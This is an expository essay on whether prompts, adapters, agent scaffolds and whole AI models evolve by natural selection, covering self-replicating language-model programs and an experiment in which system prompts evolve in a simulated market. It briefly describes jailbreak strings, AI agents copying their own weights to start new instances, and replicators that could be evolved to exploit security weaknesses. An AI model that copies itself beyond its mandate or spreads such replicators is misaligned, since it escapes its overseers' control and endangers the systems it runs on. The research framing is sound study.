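# Prompts, adapters, agent scaffolds and code as Darwinian replicators, compared with whole AI models

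## What makes a population Darwinian, and what the small artifacts are

Natural selection is the process by which a population changes because its members differ, pass their differences on to offspring, and reproduce at different rates. Charles Darwin proposed it in 1859 to explain plants and animals. The definition doesn't refer to biology, and philosophers and scientists have since applied it to the genes inside an organism, the cells of a body, and even songs and words. More recently, some writers have argued that AI systems already evolve by natural selection, since developers copy and modify successful versions and drop the ones that fail. Others reply that a few companies deliberately design and train the leading models, which looks more like engineering, or at most like dog breeding.

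That argument is mostly about whole models, the large trained networks behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. People also use these networks with much smaller files, such as plain-English instructions, sets of extra weights, and the program code that lets a model use a computer. Such a file, called an *artifact*, changes what an AI system does without being the whole model. The large network it runs on is the *base model*. People copy artifacts, modify them, share them with strangers and forget about them, and far more people do this than train models. Artifacts somewhat resemble a population of organisms, but whether they form a Darwinian population depends on what natural selection requires.

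### Lewontin's three conditions

The geneticist Richard Lewontin gave the standard short answer in 1970 and improved it in 1980. In the later version, a population evolves by natural selection if it meets three conditions:

- Variation: its members differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
- Heredity: the variation is partly heritable, so that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated individuals.
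- Differences in reproduction: some variants leave more offspring than others, immediately or in later generations.

The 1970 wording set a stronger condition, that fitness itself (roughly, success in leaving offspring) passes from parent to child. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, whose work supplies much of the vocabulary in this area, explained in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007) that this is too strict, because only the trait has to be heritable. Suppose tall individuals leave more offspring than short ones, and height runs in families. The next generation will be taller even if, by then, height no longer affects anyone's success.

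His own summary also adds a requirement that Lewontin left out, that the variation must cause the differences in reproduction. If individuals with some trait have more children by accident, the trait spreads, but selection has not acted on it. The same is true of a useless trait that spreads because it happens to accompany a useful one. This could matter for files, since a prompt may spread because a famous developer posted it and not because of its wording.

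Even when all three conditions hold, a population can stay exactly as it was. The philosopher Robert Brandon's example concerns wealth. In Godfrey-Smith's numerical version, twelve individuals score 2, 1.67 or 1.33 on some trait, and the high scorers have more offspring. Children resemble their parents fairly well: the slope of the line that best predicts a child's score from its parent's, a common measure of heritability, is 0.74. But some children come out one step lower than their parents, and the new generation has the same make-up as the old one. An equation named after George Price separates the two influences:

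ΔZ̄ = Cov(w, Z) + E_w(ΔZ)

ΔZ̄ is the change in the population's average score. Cov(w, Z) is the covariance between an individual's score Z and its relative fitness w (its number of offspring divided by the population's average). E_w(ΔZ) is the average slippage between parent and child, weighted by fitness. In the example, selection contributes about +0.11 and slippage about −0.11, so the average score stays the same. This kind of slippage is a *mutation bias*, a tendency of the copying process to push a trait one way even without selection. Such a bias would not be surprising when the copier is a language model that rewrites text.

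Lewontin's conditions do not require variation to be random or humans to be uninvolved. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* states that evolution can occur with *directed variation*, meaning changes proposed as improvements, although selection may then explain less of the result. It also states that the distinction between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance within biology. So deliberate editing by people does not rule prompts out.

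### A matter of degree

The cells of a worker ant pass Lewontin's test. They divide, daughter cells resemble their parents, mutations make them differ, and some mutations affect how readily they divide. Yet natural selection among these cells can produce very little. Kim Sterelny gives this example in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011), which consists of three reviews of Godfrey-Smith's book of the same name and his replies.

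In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2009) handles such cases by replacing the yes-or-no test with a graded one. *Paradigm* populations meet the Darwinian criteria strongly and can build new and complex structures, while *marginal* ones meet the criteria only weakly or in part. O'Connor's (2012) review, *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, also mentions a grade between the two, the *minimal* population. The ant's cells seem to belong there, since they are clearly Darwinian but have little room to evolve new structures. Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich have applied this graded picture to AI.

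Godfrey-Smith places a population by its position on five scales, each of which runs, at least in principle, from zero to one.

*Fidelity* (H) is how closely a copy resembles its parent. If it is too low, errors accumulate faster than selection can remove them, and improvements are lost. Biologists call this an error catastrophe, and the first self-copying molecules had to avoid it. Fidelity can also be too high, because perfect copying produces nothing new.

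*Variation* (V) is how many heritable differences the population contains. David Queller, the biologist among the three reviewers, points to stretches of the genome that do not currently vary. Selection cannot act on them until a mutation produces a second version.

*Competitive interaction* (α) is the degree to which one member's reproductive success reduces the prospects of the others. Sterelny gives the example of Canberra's possums. Those on Black Mountain only occasionally meet those on nearby Mount Ainslie, because part of the city separates them, and it is hard to say whether they are one population or two. He regards α as a placeholder for something more complicated. A tree in a large forest competes with its neighbours, which compete with theirs, but it has a negligible effect on a tree a kilometre away.

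John Matthewson refined this part of the framework in a 2015 article on how to define paradigm Darwinian populations. He agreed that competition for reproduction is central, but argued that a paradigm population also needs exchangeability, a notion he drew from the biologist Alan Templeton. Roughly, this means that one member must be able to take another's place. Queller reads α in much this way. If one lineage could never displace another, the two do not belong to the same population. This test is quite demanding for files. A prompt that turns a model into a tax adviser and a prompt that makes it write limericks may sit in the same online library, but neither can replace the other.

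*Continuity* (C) is the smoothness of the fitness landscape, meaning how far small changes in an organism make only small changes in its fitness. Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger's model of the evolution of the eye assumes a smooth landscape, in which each small gain in sharpness of vision brings a small gain in fitness. In a rugged landscape, two nearly identical variants can differ greatly in fitness, so a lineage has no gradual path to higher fitness and gets stuck.

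*Dependence on intrinsic traits* (S) is how much differences in reproduction depend on individuals' own characteristics rather than where they happen to be. If lightning kills one of two near-identical animals and the other goes on to have a large family, their reproduction differs but S is low. Possums can inherit a good location because they tend to breed near their birthplace, but on Godfrey-Smith's account, selection for location can only move the population from place to place.

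Sterelny doubts that intrinsic traits deserve this special place. Some ancestral beavers had better dams and lodges than others and left more young as a result. Selection built the modern dam out of such differences, even though a dam is not part of a beaver. He makes a related objection with the bullhorn acacia, a tree that houses and feeds the ants that guard it. The tree and its ants look like a single adapted unit, but they reproduce separately. Godfrey-Smith replies that two separate Darwinian populations shaped the partnership, each serving as part of the other's environment. Similarly, every artifact works only in partnership with a base model, so it will often be unclear how much of an artifact's success is due to the file and how much to the model.

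Scores for properties such as continuity and fidelity can only be rough. O'Connor shows that a single number can be misleading for continuity. A landscape that is moderately smooth throughout may have the same average as one that is half flat and half jagged, even though evolution on the two differs completely. Fidelity has a similar problem, since a population may pass on some traits faithfully and others hardly at all. Godfrey-Smith responds by using only high, intermediate and low, or just high and low, and calls the whole scheme a heuristic device. That seems right for AI artifacts too, since any more precise score would be made up.

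### Why speed has to be added

O'Connor reports that Godfrey-Smith describes his list of parameters as "obviously incomplete". Burian (2010), in another review titled *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, counts at least eight in total, and none of those eight concerns time. The extra three concern how collectives such as bodies and insect colonies reproduce: whether a new collective starts from a narrow bottleneck, whether some members specialise in reproduction, and how integrated the collective is.

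An example from the 2007 article shows how much the timing of reproduction can matter. Individuals of types A and B reproduce by splitting into two faithful copies, A once a day and B once every two days. Each individual has exactly two offspring, so by Lewontin's 1980 conditions the types do not differ in reproduction. But after ten days one A has 1,024 descendants and one B has 32. This is why Godfrey-Smith refers to different *rates* of reproduction in his summary. The example is simplified, but Sterelny suggests that selection for speed is arguably the most widespread kind among bacteria.

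*Turnover* is how quickly one generation of copies replaces another. High turnover does not make a population more Darwinian, and elephants illustrate natural selection as well as bacteria do. Turnover matters when comparing AI artifacts with whole models because both change over the same period. A company may need months to produce a new base model, during which a popular prompt could go through hundreds of revisions. Even if prompts and models scored the same on all five scales, selection would have had far more chances to act on the prompts. Each new base model also changes the conditions under which every artifact works, so an artifact with slow turnover may never adapt to one model before the next arrives.

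### Replicators, reproducers and copying by a host

A *replicator* is anything whose structure is copied, so that copies of copies resemble the original. Richard Dawkins built his account of evolution around replicators, with genes as the main example. A *reproducer* only has to produce something that resembles it to some degree. People are reproducers but not replicators, because a child combines genes from both parents and is a copy of neither.

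Godfrey-Smith doubts that evolution needs replicators. Average height can rise over generations even if no two individuals ever have the same height. Offspring need only resemble their parents more than they resemble randomly chosen members of the population, whereas replication involves some absolute standard of faithful copying. Sterelny accepts this but thinks that complex design accumulates from small improvements, that these survive only if inheritance is very accurate, and that every workable system of very accurate inheritance seems to depend, directly or indirectly, on replication. He calls this the Williams-Dawkins conjecture.

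Search is much faster when it accumulates partial successes. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, revisits a puzzle of Dawkins's in which a lock with 23 lettered wheels has to spell out a phrase from *Hamlet*. At one guess a second, spinning all the wheels every time would take about 10²⁵ years. Keeping each correct letter cuts the expected time to about ten minutes. If correct letters are lost too often, the search passes an error threshold and becomes effectively random again.

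Arthur also argues that this kind of accumulation needs no reproduction or population, since one lock is enough, which makes his category looser than Lewontin's. Often one engineer keeps revising one prompt in place, so there is no population. Arthur's conditions might cover this process, except that he requires features to vary randomly, and an engineer's revisions are not random.

Digital files can reproduce in two ways. Downloading a file makes a bit-for-bit identical replica. Asking a language model to rewrite it produces an offspring that may share no sentences with its parent but still resemble it more than it resembles any other file in circulation. How faithfully rewriting preserves the parent's features is an open question, and possibly the most important one.

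A file can't copy itself unaided, just as a virus can't reproduce without the machinery of the cell it infects. Godfrey-Smith calls such things "scaffolded reproducers". Because "scaffold" has another meaning in AI software, *host-copied reproducer* is a safer name for something copied by machinery outside itself. In Godfrey-Smith's view, things that depend on a host in this way can still evolve in the full sense. HIV, for example, is a host-copied reproducer and also a standard example of something that evolves. Host-copied reproducers are fragile in one way, because they can no longer reproduce if the host's machinery disappears. Queller makes this dependence look ordinary by comparing it to that of cowbirds, which are considered fully Darwinian even though they lay their eggs in other birds' nests and need the foster parents to raise their young.

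Another objection applies specifically to files. The philosopher James Griesemer holds that in true reproduction a piece of the parent becomes part of the offspring, as when a cell divides, which he calls material overlap (Griesemer 2013, in *Scaffolded Development*). A downloaded file has no such overlap with the original. Godfrey-Smith gives natural counterexamples such as prions, misfolded proteins that cause other proteins to take on their shape without passing on any matter.

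Daniel Dennett challenged him with a case closer to computing. A couple have their genomes sequenced, a program shuffles the two sequences as sperm and egg formation would, and a laboratory builds the resulting DNA and places it in an egg. Godfrey-Smith agreed that the baby is the couple's offspring, which means descent can pass through a computer. *Are synthetic genomes parts of a genetic lineage?* similarly concludes that the genomes laboratories have already assembled belong to the lineage of the genome that served as their pattern, even though outside machinery built them.

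Descent requires an identifiable parent. Godfrey-Smith notes that all talk of heritability and fitness presupposes knowing who is whose parent. Files vary a lot in how easily their parents can be identified. Version-control systems, which programmers use to record every change to their code, store the exact ancestry of each version, but a user who half remembers three prompts from a forum and types out a fourth leaves no record of where it came from.

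### The artifacts

A **system prompt** is the text a model receives before the user's first message. It sets out the model's role, its tone, what it must refuse and which tools it can use, and may run from one sentence to many pages. A product's developers write it. Others copy and paste it in seconds, including colleagues, users of public prompt collections and rivals who extract it from the product. An edit takes minutes at most and takes effect in the next conversation.

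A **jailbreak string** is text written to make a model ignore its safety training. Some are short stories or role-plays, and others are apparent gibberish found by automated search. Users can share them in forums and chat groups in seconds. Rewording one by hand takes a few minutes, though an automated search for a new one can take much longer. The company behind the model tries to make these strings stop working.

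A **LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter** is a set of numbers that modifies how a base model computes without changing its stored weights. The base model stores what it has learned in large tables of weights. For some of these tables, the adapter supplies two thin tables, B and A, and the system adds their product to the original table W, so that it computes with W + BA instead of W. A table W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers, while thin tables of width 8 hold 65,536 between them, or 0.4 per cent as many. People share adapters on sites such as Hugging Face, and a download usually takes seconds or minutes. Editing the numbers by hand isn't practical, so a new version normally requires another training run, which can take anything from minutes to days, although people can also blend two existing adapters arithmetically.

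An **agent scaffold**, or harness, is the set of prompts and tool code that turns a base model into an agent, a system that carries out tasks over many steps. Typically a program calls the model, runs the commands it outputs, feeds back the results and determines when to stop. Programmers can copy a scaffold in seconds by duplicating its code repository, and in some experiments AI agents do the copying and rewriting themselves. Changing a line takes a minute, but testing whether the change helped can take hours because the agent has to attempt a set of tasks.

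A **skill** is a packaged set of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads when a task needs it, such as filling in a certain form or laying out a company's slides. It is a small folder with a main text file. Users install skills from shared collections in seconds, and anyone who can write clear instructions can alter one in a few minutes.

A **tool configuration**, the shortest of these, is a structured list of the outside programs an agent may call, with their addresses, settings and permissions. Teams copy it with the rest of a project, often without reading it. Editing it takes seconds, but a misplaced comma can break the whole configuration.

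Copying a whole model is not especially slow for anyone who has the file, but making a different model worth copying takes months. With the small files, both steps are usually quick, so it would be easy to mistake frequent copying for evolution. For any of these files, it is harder to establish whether a change in its contents alters how often people or programs copy it, whether later copies keep the change, and whether either of these applies more to the file than to the base model it runs on.

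## Whole models and the code that builds them

People use "reproduction" both for copying a model's weight file and for training a successor to the model, and someone arguing about evolving AI can switch between the two meanings without anyone noticing.

When a company starts another instance of a model, or someone downloads a model with published weights, the result is an exact copy. Selection can still occur. Claude, GPT and Gemini models differ, their copies keep those differences, and if customers come to prefer Claude, Anthropic will run more copies of it. All of Lewontin's conditions therefore hold. But copying never produces a new model, so selection can only change the proportions of the models already in use. Once the favourites have displaced the rest, selection stops until somebody trains a new model.

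Training a successor produces something new, but a company can reuse its training code and data, continue training from an existing network instead of starting from random numbers, and train on text that an earlier model wrote. The successor may share no weights with its predecessor and still resemble it in tone, knowledge and weaknesses. In that case, it inherits these traits mostly through the recipe for building the model and only partly through the earlier model itself.

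### Fidelity, variation and turnover at the frontier

It is hard to judge how faithfully a successor model copies its predecessor, because developers publish little about what they reuse. They aren't aiming for a faithful copy, since they train the successor to do better. But the successor probably resembles its predecessor more than it resembles a rival's model, which is all that Lewontin's heredity condition requires.

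Even that is less clear when companies train models on the outputs of each other's models, which is called distillation. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, cite Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese company MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude for distillation. They also mention that GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, often identifies itself as Claude, but they put little weight on this because GLM-5 could have picked up the name from AI-written text on the web. If distillation is common, though, a model may have several parents of unequal importance, some at rival companies, and outsiders can't work out how much each contributed.

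Variation is limited because very few companies are at the frontier, and in a population this small, chance can easily outweigh quality. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmark results into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. It lists 13 reasoning models (models that work through a problem before answering) that set a record between September 2024 and June 2026. OpenAI made ten of them, Google two and Anthropic one. According to Epoch AI, every model to lead the index since 2023 came from the United States. More than twenty other organisations appear further down the table, but the cost keeps most of them away from the top. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch's data to put the most expensive training run at hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the figure for GPT-4 in 2023. In 2024 Epoch AI calculated that the cost of final training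 runs was growing 2.4-fold a year, which would take the largest past a billion dollars by 2027.

There is more variation inside the companies. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went on the final training runs of released models. Final runs took 22.6 per cent of the research computing budget at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai. The rest went on work such as experiments at various scales, synthetic data and models that were never released. So staff carry out a kind of selection, trying many variants and discarding most of them before release. Outsiders can't tell whether the trials also form a population, with later trials descending from earlier ones, because the companies keep the records private.

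Developers replace their models more quickly than the training costs would suggest. According to Epoch AI's dates, OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and six numbered successors by July 2026, about one every eight weeks. In November 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released flagship models within ten days, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

The leading model also changes quickly. GPT-4 stayed at the top of the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI found that the next-longest stay, by OpenAI's o1, was a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* adds that the lead had changed 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and that the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. These figures date from July 2026. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place (Mantell and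 Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and by 11 November Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

However, when a Claude model overtakes a GPT model, the new leader isn't the old one's offspring, so the seven-week figure reflects competition more than generational turnover. Version numbers are not a much better measure of generations, because they don't show whether the company trained a new network or continued training an old one.

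The rise in scores, about 14 points a year since September 2024, is also weak evidence of selection. Suppose three companies have models that score 150, 152 and 154, and each replaces its model with one successor that scores five points more. The average rises by five points, but every model left exactly one offspring, so the covariance term in Price's equation is zero and the whole gain comes from the difference between parent and child. Some selection does occur in practice, because companies abandon some lines of models and popular models earn the money that pays for successors. But most of the gain probably comes from the changes engineers make between versions.

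### Programs that copy themselves

This shows only that companies don't currently make models that reproduce in a fully Darwinian way, not that such models are impossible. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out that a self-reproducing machine must contain a description of itself and use it twice, once as instructions for building the offspring and once as something to copy into the offspring. A quine, a program that prints its own source code, works on the same principle. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a quine as having two parts, data holding a template of the program and instructions that insert the data into the template and print the result.

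A quine that copies itself perfectly does not evolve, because its copies don't vary. In the early 1990s the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer in which self-copying programs mutate, recombine, and compete for processor time and memory. He designed its instruction set to make programs easier to alter and rearrange. Charles Ofria, Chris Adami and C. Titus Brown started a successor, Avida, at Caltech in 1993, and biologists have used it to study evolution. These systems leave little doubt that software can form a Darwinian population, though their programs were tiny and ran in environments built for them.

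In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, a November 2026 manuscript, Arend Hintze brings this tradition to language models. Hintze wanted the language model itself to reproduce. Researchers had already evolved neural networks, but an outside algorithm copied and mutated them. Others have used language models to rewrite programs, including agents that edit their own code, but in that work the model supplies the changes and something other than the model reproduces.

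His cycle has four steps:

1. An environment, which he calls the box, runs a short program.
2. The program writes a training script, which trains a small language model on a single text, namely the program.
3. The box gives the trained model a fixed opening phrase, and the model writes out what it has memorised, one byte at a time.
4. The box treats the result as the offspring and runs it.

The program serves both as instructions and as training data, which is von Neumann's double use of a description. The model samples each byte from its own probabilities, so it occasionally gets one wrong, and these errors are the mutations. The better the model memorises the program, the fewer mutations its offspring carry.

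The box applies the same rules to every program and never inspects or chooses an offspring's contents. It also stops programs from reaching the internet or reading one another's folders, so a model can't cheat by copying its parent's weights to reproduce. The result is a host-copied reproducer, as defined earlier, and Hintze compares his replicators to viruses.

In this system, each generation passes a short program, stored as a text file, to the next. Hintze likens training to the development of an organism, with the program as the genome. The program builds a new model, which writes the program out again and has no further part in the lineage. So although his title refers to self-replicating language models, the copied program is closer in size and kind to a prompt or a piece of agent code than to a frontier model.

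### The 1,791-byte ancestor

The first ancestor was 1,791 bytes long and trained a network with about 1.2 million parameters. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote it and ran the experiments, and Hintze checked the work. Hintze followed one lineage for three generations. Each model wrote 20 offspring, and the first one that worked founded the next generation. Across the three generations, 14, 15 and 14 of the 20 offspring, respectively, were exact copies of their parent.

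The other 17 each contained at least one wrong character, and none could reproduce. In one, the error changed the name under which the program saved its trained model, so the box couldn't find the model. Nearly every character of a short program matters, so the fitness landscape is about as rugged as it could be. This ancestor would score close to zero on Godfrey-Smith's continuity scale.

Because every mutation was lethal, Hintze could not tell from the lineage whether offspring inherit mutations. So he added 1,027 bytes of comments, text that a computer ignores when it runs a program, and waited for an error to occur there. One model misspelled a word in a comment. All 20 of its children carried the misspelling, and so did all 20 offspring of one of those children. This shows that his replicators can inherit a mutation, at least a harmless one.

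Hintze also tested whether other models could write such a program from his description of the box. Five of nine flagship models succeeded, as did two of seven open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. None of the 18 smaller or compressed models he ran on his own hardware succeeded. The provider's content filter blocked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, although the same model had written every program in the study as a coding assistant.

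### Five ways for a language model to reproduce

Hintze compares five modes of reproduction, of which he tested three.

| Mode | What the offspring inherits | Where variation comes from | Cost of a copy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the weight file | The weights, exactly | Nowhere | A file copy | Replicates but cannot evolve |
| Retrain from a program each generation | The program | Errors in writing it out | Training a small model | Replicates, and selection improves it |
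| Use the weights as the genome | The weights | Changes made by a program that the weights produce | A file copy | Populations die out, stop mutating or stall |
| Teach a new model | The program and some of the parent's knowledge | Errors in writing the program out | Billions of tokens and days of computing | The program survives almost intact, the knowledge only in part |
| Copy the weights and fine-tune | The weights and a set of training texts | Changes to the texts | One fine-tuning run | Not tested |

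According to Hintze, an AI agent with access to its own weight file can copy it and start a new instance, and other researchers have already shown that such copying works. People worried about AI escaping usually have this kind of replication in mind. It is the least interesting kind in Darwinian terms because every copy is the same.

### Selection on copying accuracy

The first ancestor copied itself too well to leave much room for improvement. For the next experiment, Hintze deliberately made a program that copied itself badly, with only about 5.5 per cent of its offspring exact. He also included 48 lines of simple arithmetic, which he called genes, and used their totals to set features of the network such as its width and how fast it learned, so that an error in one of these lines could shift a setting slightly without breaking the program.

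A population of 100 such programs then competed. Each received the same computing budget B, spent C of it training its model, and paid a fixed price R for every offspring. The number of offspring was therefore

k = max(0, ⌊(B − C)/R⌋)

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. With a budget of 40 units, a training cost of 15.6 and a price of 1, the ancestor had 24 offspring. The box pooled everyone's offspring and drew 100 at random for the next generation. Nobody scored the programs. A program did well if it trained cheaply and if its offspring worked.

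Over 16 generations the share of exact copies rose from 5.5 to 92 per cent. In generations 1 to 3, only 7 to 12 of the 100 programs worked. Two mutations explain the recovery. Each deleted a line break, which joined two genes and disabled both. One mutation widened the network and the other made it learn faster. Every working program in the last generation descended from the ancestor through these two mutations.

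This is a small result, from one population with a designed ancestor, but it meets the Darwinian conditions more fully than anything recorded for frontier models. The programs varied, their offspring inherited the variation, and the variation caused the differences in reproduction. No human chose which programs reproduced, though humans wrote the rules and placed the genes where errors could be useful.

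In an earlier version of the experiment, the box chose parents by how little training they did, without checking that their offspring worked. In generation 17, a mutant that barely trained its model took 99 of the 100 places. Because its offspring couldn't reproduce, the population was extinct a generation later.

### What improves and what decays

Hintze then asked whether such a replicator could get better at anything besides copying. He followed three single lineages, in which the fittest child at each step replaced its parent. These lineages are closer to the one lock in Arthur's example than to true populations, except that siblings compete at every step.

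One lineage had to learn a simple game in which a block falls and the player must catch it if it is small and avoid it if it is large. The player has a blind spot, so it can't judge the size from a single glance and has to remember what it has already seen. The program carried the playing strategy as 64 letters. The lineage played perfectly after 107 steps, which took 1.25 hours on one graphics processor. A version of the same search without any language model improved about as fast. The speed came from a device that Hintze had built into the training script, which varied the 64 letters, on average about four per offspring, and left the rest of the program alone. He expects adaptation to be much slower without it, because a model that memorises well rarely makes the errors that selection needs.

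The other two lineages competed on copying themselves accurately and with little computation, and the other content they carried decayed. One held an abridged short story as comments. It cut the computation needed for a copy more than 20,000-fold, partly by losing its attention layer, the component that lets a language model relate one part of a text to another. The story lost its title and shrank from 2,141 to 1,282 bytes, since a shorter text takes less computation to copy. The other lineage held 100 facts and could answer questions about all of them at the start. After 300 steps, mutations had altered 26 of the fact lines, and it answered 84 questions correctly. Even the game-playing lineage decayed in the parts that selection didn't act on, and an early mutation doubled the computation needed to copy it.

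Hintze also takes the game result as a warning that a small replicator selected to exploit a security weakness would be just as easy to evolve. That is plausible, but a table of 64 letters is very different from working attack code, which nearly any random change would break.

### When the weights are the genome

Retraining a model every generation takes a lot of computation, so Hintze also tried passing on the weights directly. The trained model still writes out a program, but this one copies the model's weight file and changes a few weights at random. The child inherits the altered weights and writes its own version of the program. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations, and measured fitness by performance in the falling-block game.

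None of them improved much. The ancestor handled half of the trials correctly, and the working descendants averaged 57 to 60 per cent. The copying program took up 1,430 of the 2,030 bytes that each model had to write out, so most mutations with any visible effect damaged the copying. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out because this damage built up faster than selection could remove it, much as in the error catastrophe mentioned earlier.

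Twelve populations at that rate survived because they stopped evolving. In each of them, independently, a mutation led the models to write a stray character into the line of the program that alters the weights. The character turned the rest of the line into a comment, so the program still copied the weights but no longer changed them. A lineage with this defect has a large advantage because none of its offspring carries a fatal mutation. To prevent this, Hintze gave exact copies a fitness of zero, and all 80 further populations died out.

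Most mutations that have an effect are harmful, so selection tends to lower the mutation rate. In living things the rate can't fall to zero, because very accurate copying takes extra resources and chance limits how finely selection can tune it. Software has no such minimum, because a file can be copied perfectly with almost no resources. A lineage that controls its own copying can therefore reach a state in which every offspring is identical and evolution stops. This means the accurate inheritance that the Williams-Dawkins conjecture calls for helps only up to a point, since a population that copies perfectly soon has no variation left to select. Digital artifacts can evolve only if something other than the copying supplies the changes, such as a person editing the file or a model rewriting it.

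### The cost of teaching a real model

The models in these experiments had learned only their own program. A useful model contains far more knowledge than a short program could hold, so its offspring would have to learn from the parent. Hintze tested this with Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters and is one of the smallest pre-trained models available. Alibaba trained the original on about 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Hintze was interested in what could be done on an amateur's budget, and training on that scale costs far more.

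He first trained the parent to output a replicating program, since it was much too small to invent one. When run, the program collects a large sample of text generated by the parent, sets up a child network of the same design with random weights, and trains it to match the parent's predictions. It also periodically trains the child on the program's own code.

The child learned the program well. From about one billion tokens of training onwards, most of its offspring worked and many were exact copies. It learned much less of everything else. After two billion tokens, it had recovered about a third of the parent's lead over random guessing on seven standard tests. One fitted curve levels off at about 41 per cent, but a straight line fits the data equally well, so it's unclear how much further training would help. The child kept more of the facts that the parent was surest of, and matched it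 least on text unlike the parent's own writing. Hintze studied only one generation in detail, but expects each later one to lose more as its knowledge drifts towards whatever is easy to learn. In Price's equation, this would be a mutation bias that selection would have to counteract in every generation.

The two-billion-token child took about two days to make on a rented high-end processor, which cost $100 to $200, or three days on a consumer graphics card. A better one, with ten billion tokens, would take 10 to 16 days. A single generation of 100 such children would take about four and a half years on one consumer card. Cheaper hardware would shorten this, but model size is another obstacle. The smallest model that wrote a working replicator in Hintze's tests had 27 billion parameters, 45 times as many as the model he could afford to copy.

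That leaves copying the weights and then fine-tuning the copy, or training it a little further. The offspring would inherit a capable model and a set of training texts, and changes would come from edits to the texts. Hintze didn't test this, and thinks "Lamarckian self-modification" is a better name for it than Darwinian evolution, because the offspring would inherit what its parent had learned. This mode is also the closest to what companies probably do when they build one version of a model on another, except that their staff choose the texts and decide which versions to keep.

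## System prompts: competing agents in a simulated market

Each of Hintze's programs had to train a new network to reproduce, and nearly every copying error was fatal. System prompts avoid both problems, because a computer can copy one almost instantly and a reworded prompt usually still works. Researchers can therefore easily build a population of agents that differ only in their prompts and let them compete. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Most warnings about evolving AI had been theoretical, and they wanted a concrete case in which selection produced a trait nobody had asked for.

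### The experiment

Each run had 20 agents and lasted 25 rounds. Every agent used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and in each round they all received the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). The experimenters turned off extended thinking, so an agent could work through the problem only in the text of its reply. The original system prompt had two sentences, which described the model as an assistant for an arithmetic service and told it to submit a number through a tool. Before the first round, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote this prompt separately for each agent.

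There were two markets. In both, an agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, a wrong answer also cost 500 units. In the token market, the agent paid one unit for each token it wrote, with no penalty for wrong answers.

An agent went bankrupt when its balance fell below zero, and the simulation removed it. The simulation then randomly picked one of the five survivors with the highest profit per round, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote that survivor's prompt for the replacement. The rewriting instruction asked for variation and allowed changes to structure, constraints and framing, but didn't mention money, accuracy or length. The agents didn't know the payment rules, had no memory and received no feedback, so they couldn't plan how to stay solvent.

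Under these rules, an agent breaks even in the accuracy market if 80 per cent of its answers are right, and in the token market if it writes 100 tokens per answer. In the first round, the average agent was right 37 per cent of the time and wrote about 310 tokens per answer. An agent that continued like this would lose a little over 200 units a round in either market and go bankrupt in the fifth round.

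A third, neutral condition had no payments. Each round, the simulation removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents. The prompts still varied and offspring could still resemble their parents, but performance had no effect on which prompts left copies. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times, with the same ten sets of problems in all three. The table gives averages over the ten runs.

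| | Accuracy market | Token market | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, first to last round | 37% to 94% | 37% to 10% | 38% to 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first to last round | 312 to 443 | 309 to 160 | 310 to 383 |
| Agents replaced per round | 0.74 | 1.99 | 2 |
| Original prompts (of 20) with descendants at the end | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Final agents from the largest lineage | 47% | 93% | 32% |

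The two markets started out similar but were far apart by the end, when no run of the token market had higher accuracy or token use than any run of the accuracy market.

Late in the accuracy market, the prompts contained instructions such as "Double-check your calculations" and "Work through each problem step by step". In the token market, they contained "You are a silent calculator", "Silence is mandatory" and "Do not write a single word". Nobody had asked for silence, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 happened to write such phrases while varying a prompt. Agents with those prompts wrote less, stayed solvent for longer and supplied more of the parents.

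In eight of the ten token-market runs, every final agent descended from the same one of the 20 original prompts. This never happened in the neutral condition, where agents were replaced just as often, so rapid turnover can't explain it. Fewer founding lineages also survived in the accuracy market than in the neutral condition, even though far fewer agents were replaced.

The accuracy market had only about 18 replacements per run, fewer than the number of agents. Much of its improvement probably came from selecting among the original 20 prompts, some of which must already have led the model to show its working. In the token market, the average agent was still writing 160 tokens in the last round, 60 more than it could afford. Perhaps 25 rounds were too few, or rewriting added words about as fast as bankruptcy removed them.

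Every agent submitted an answer in every round, so none of the 1,751 prompts broke the way one wrong character broke Hintze's programs. These prompts would rank much higher than those programs on Godfrey-Smith's scale of continuity. The results also suggest that a rewritten prompt still resembles its parent to some degree, because the populations could hardly have diverged so far otherwise. Comparing each prompt's token use with its parent's would test this more directly.

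### Separating selection from rewriting

Accuracy also rose in the neutral condition, where accurate agents had no advantage. A plausible reason is that Claude Sonnet 4.6 tends to add detail when it rewrites a short prompt, and the added detail leads an agent to work more carefully. Such a mutation bias could also account for part of the gain in the accuracy market.

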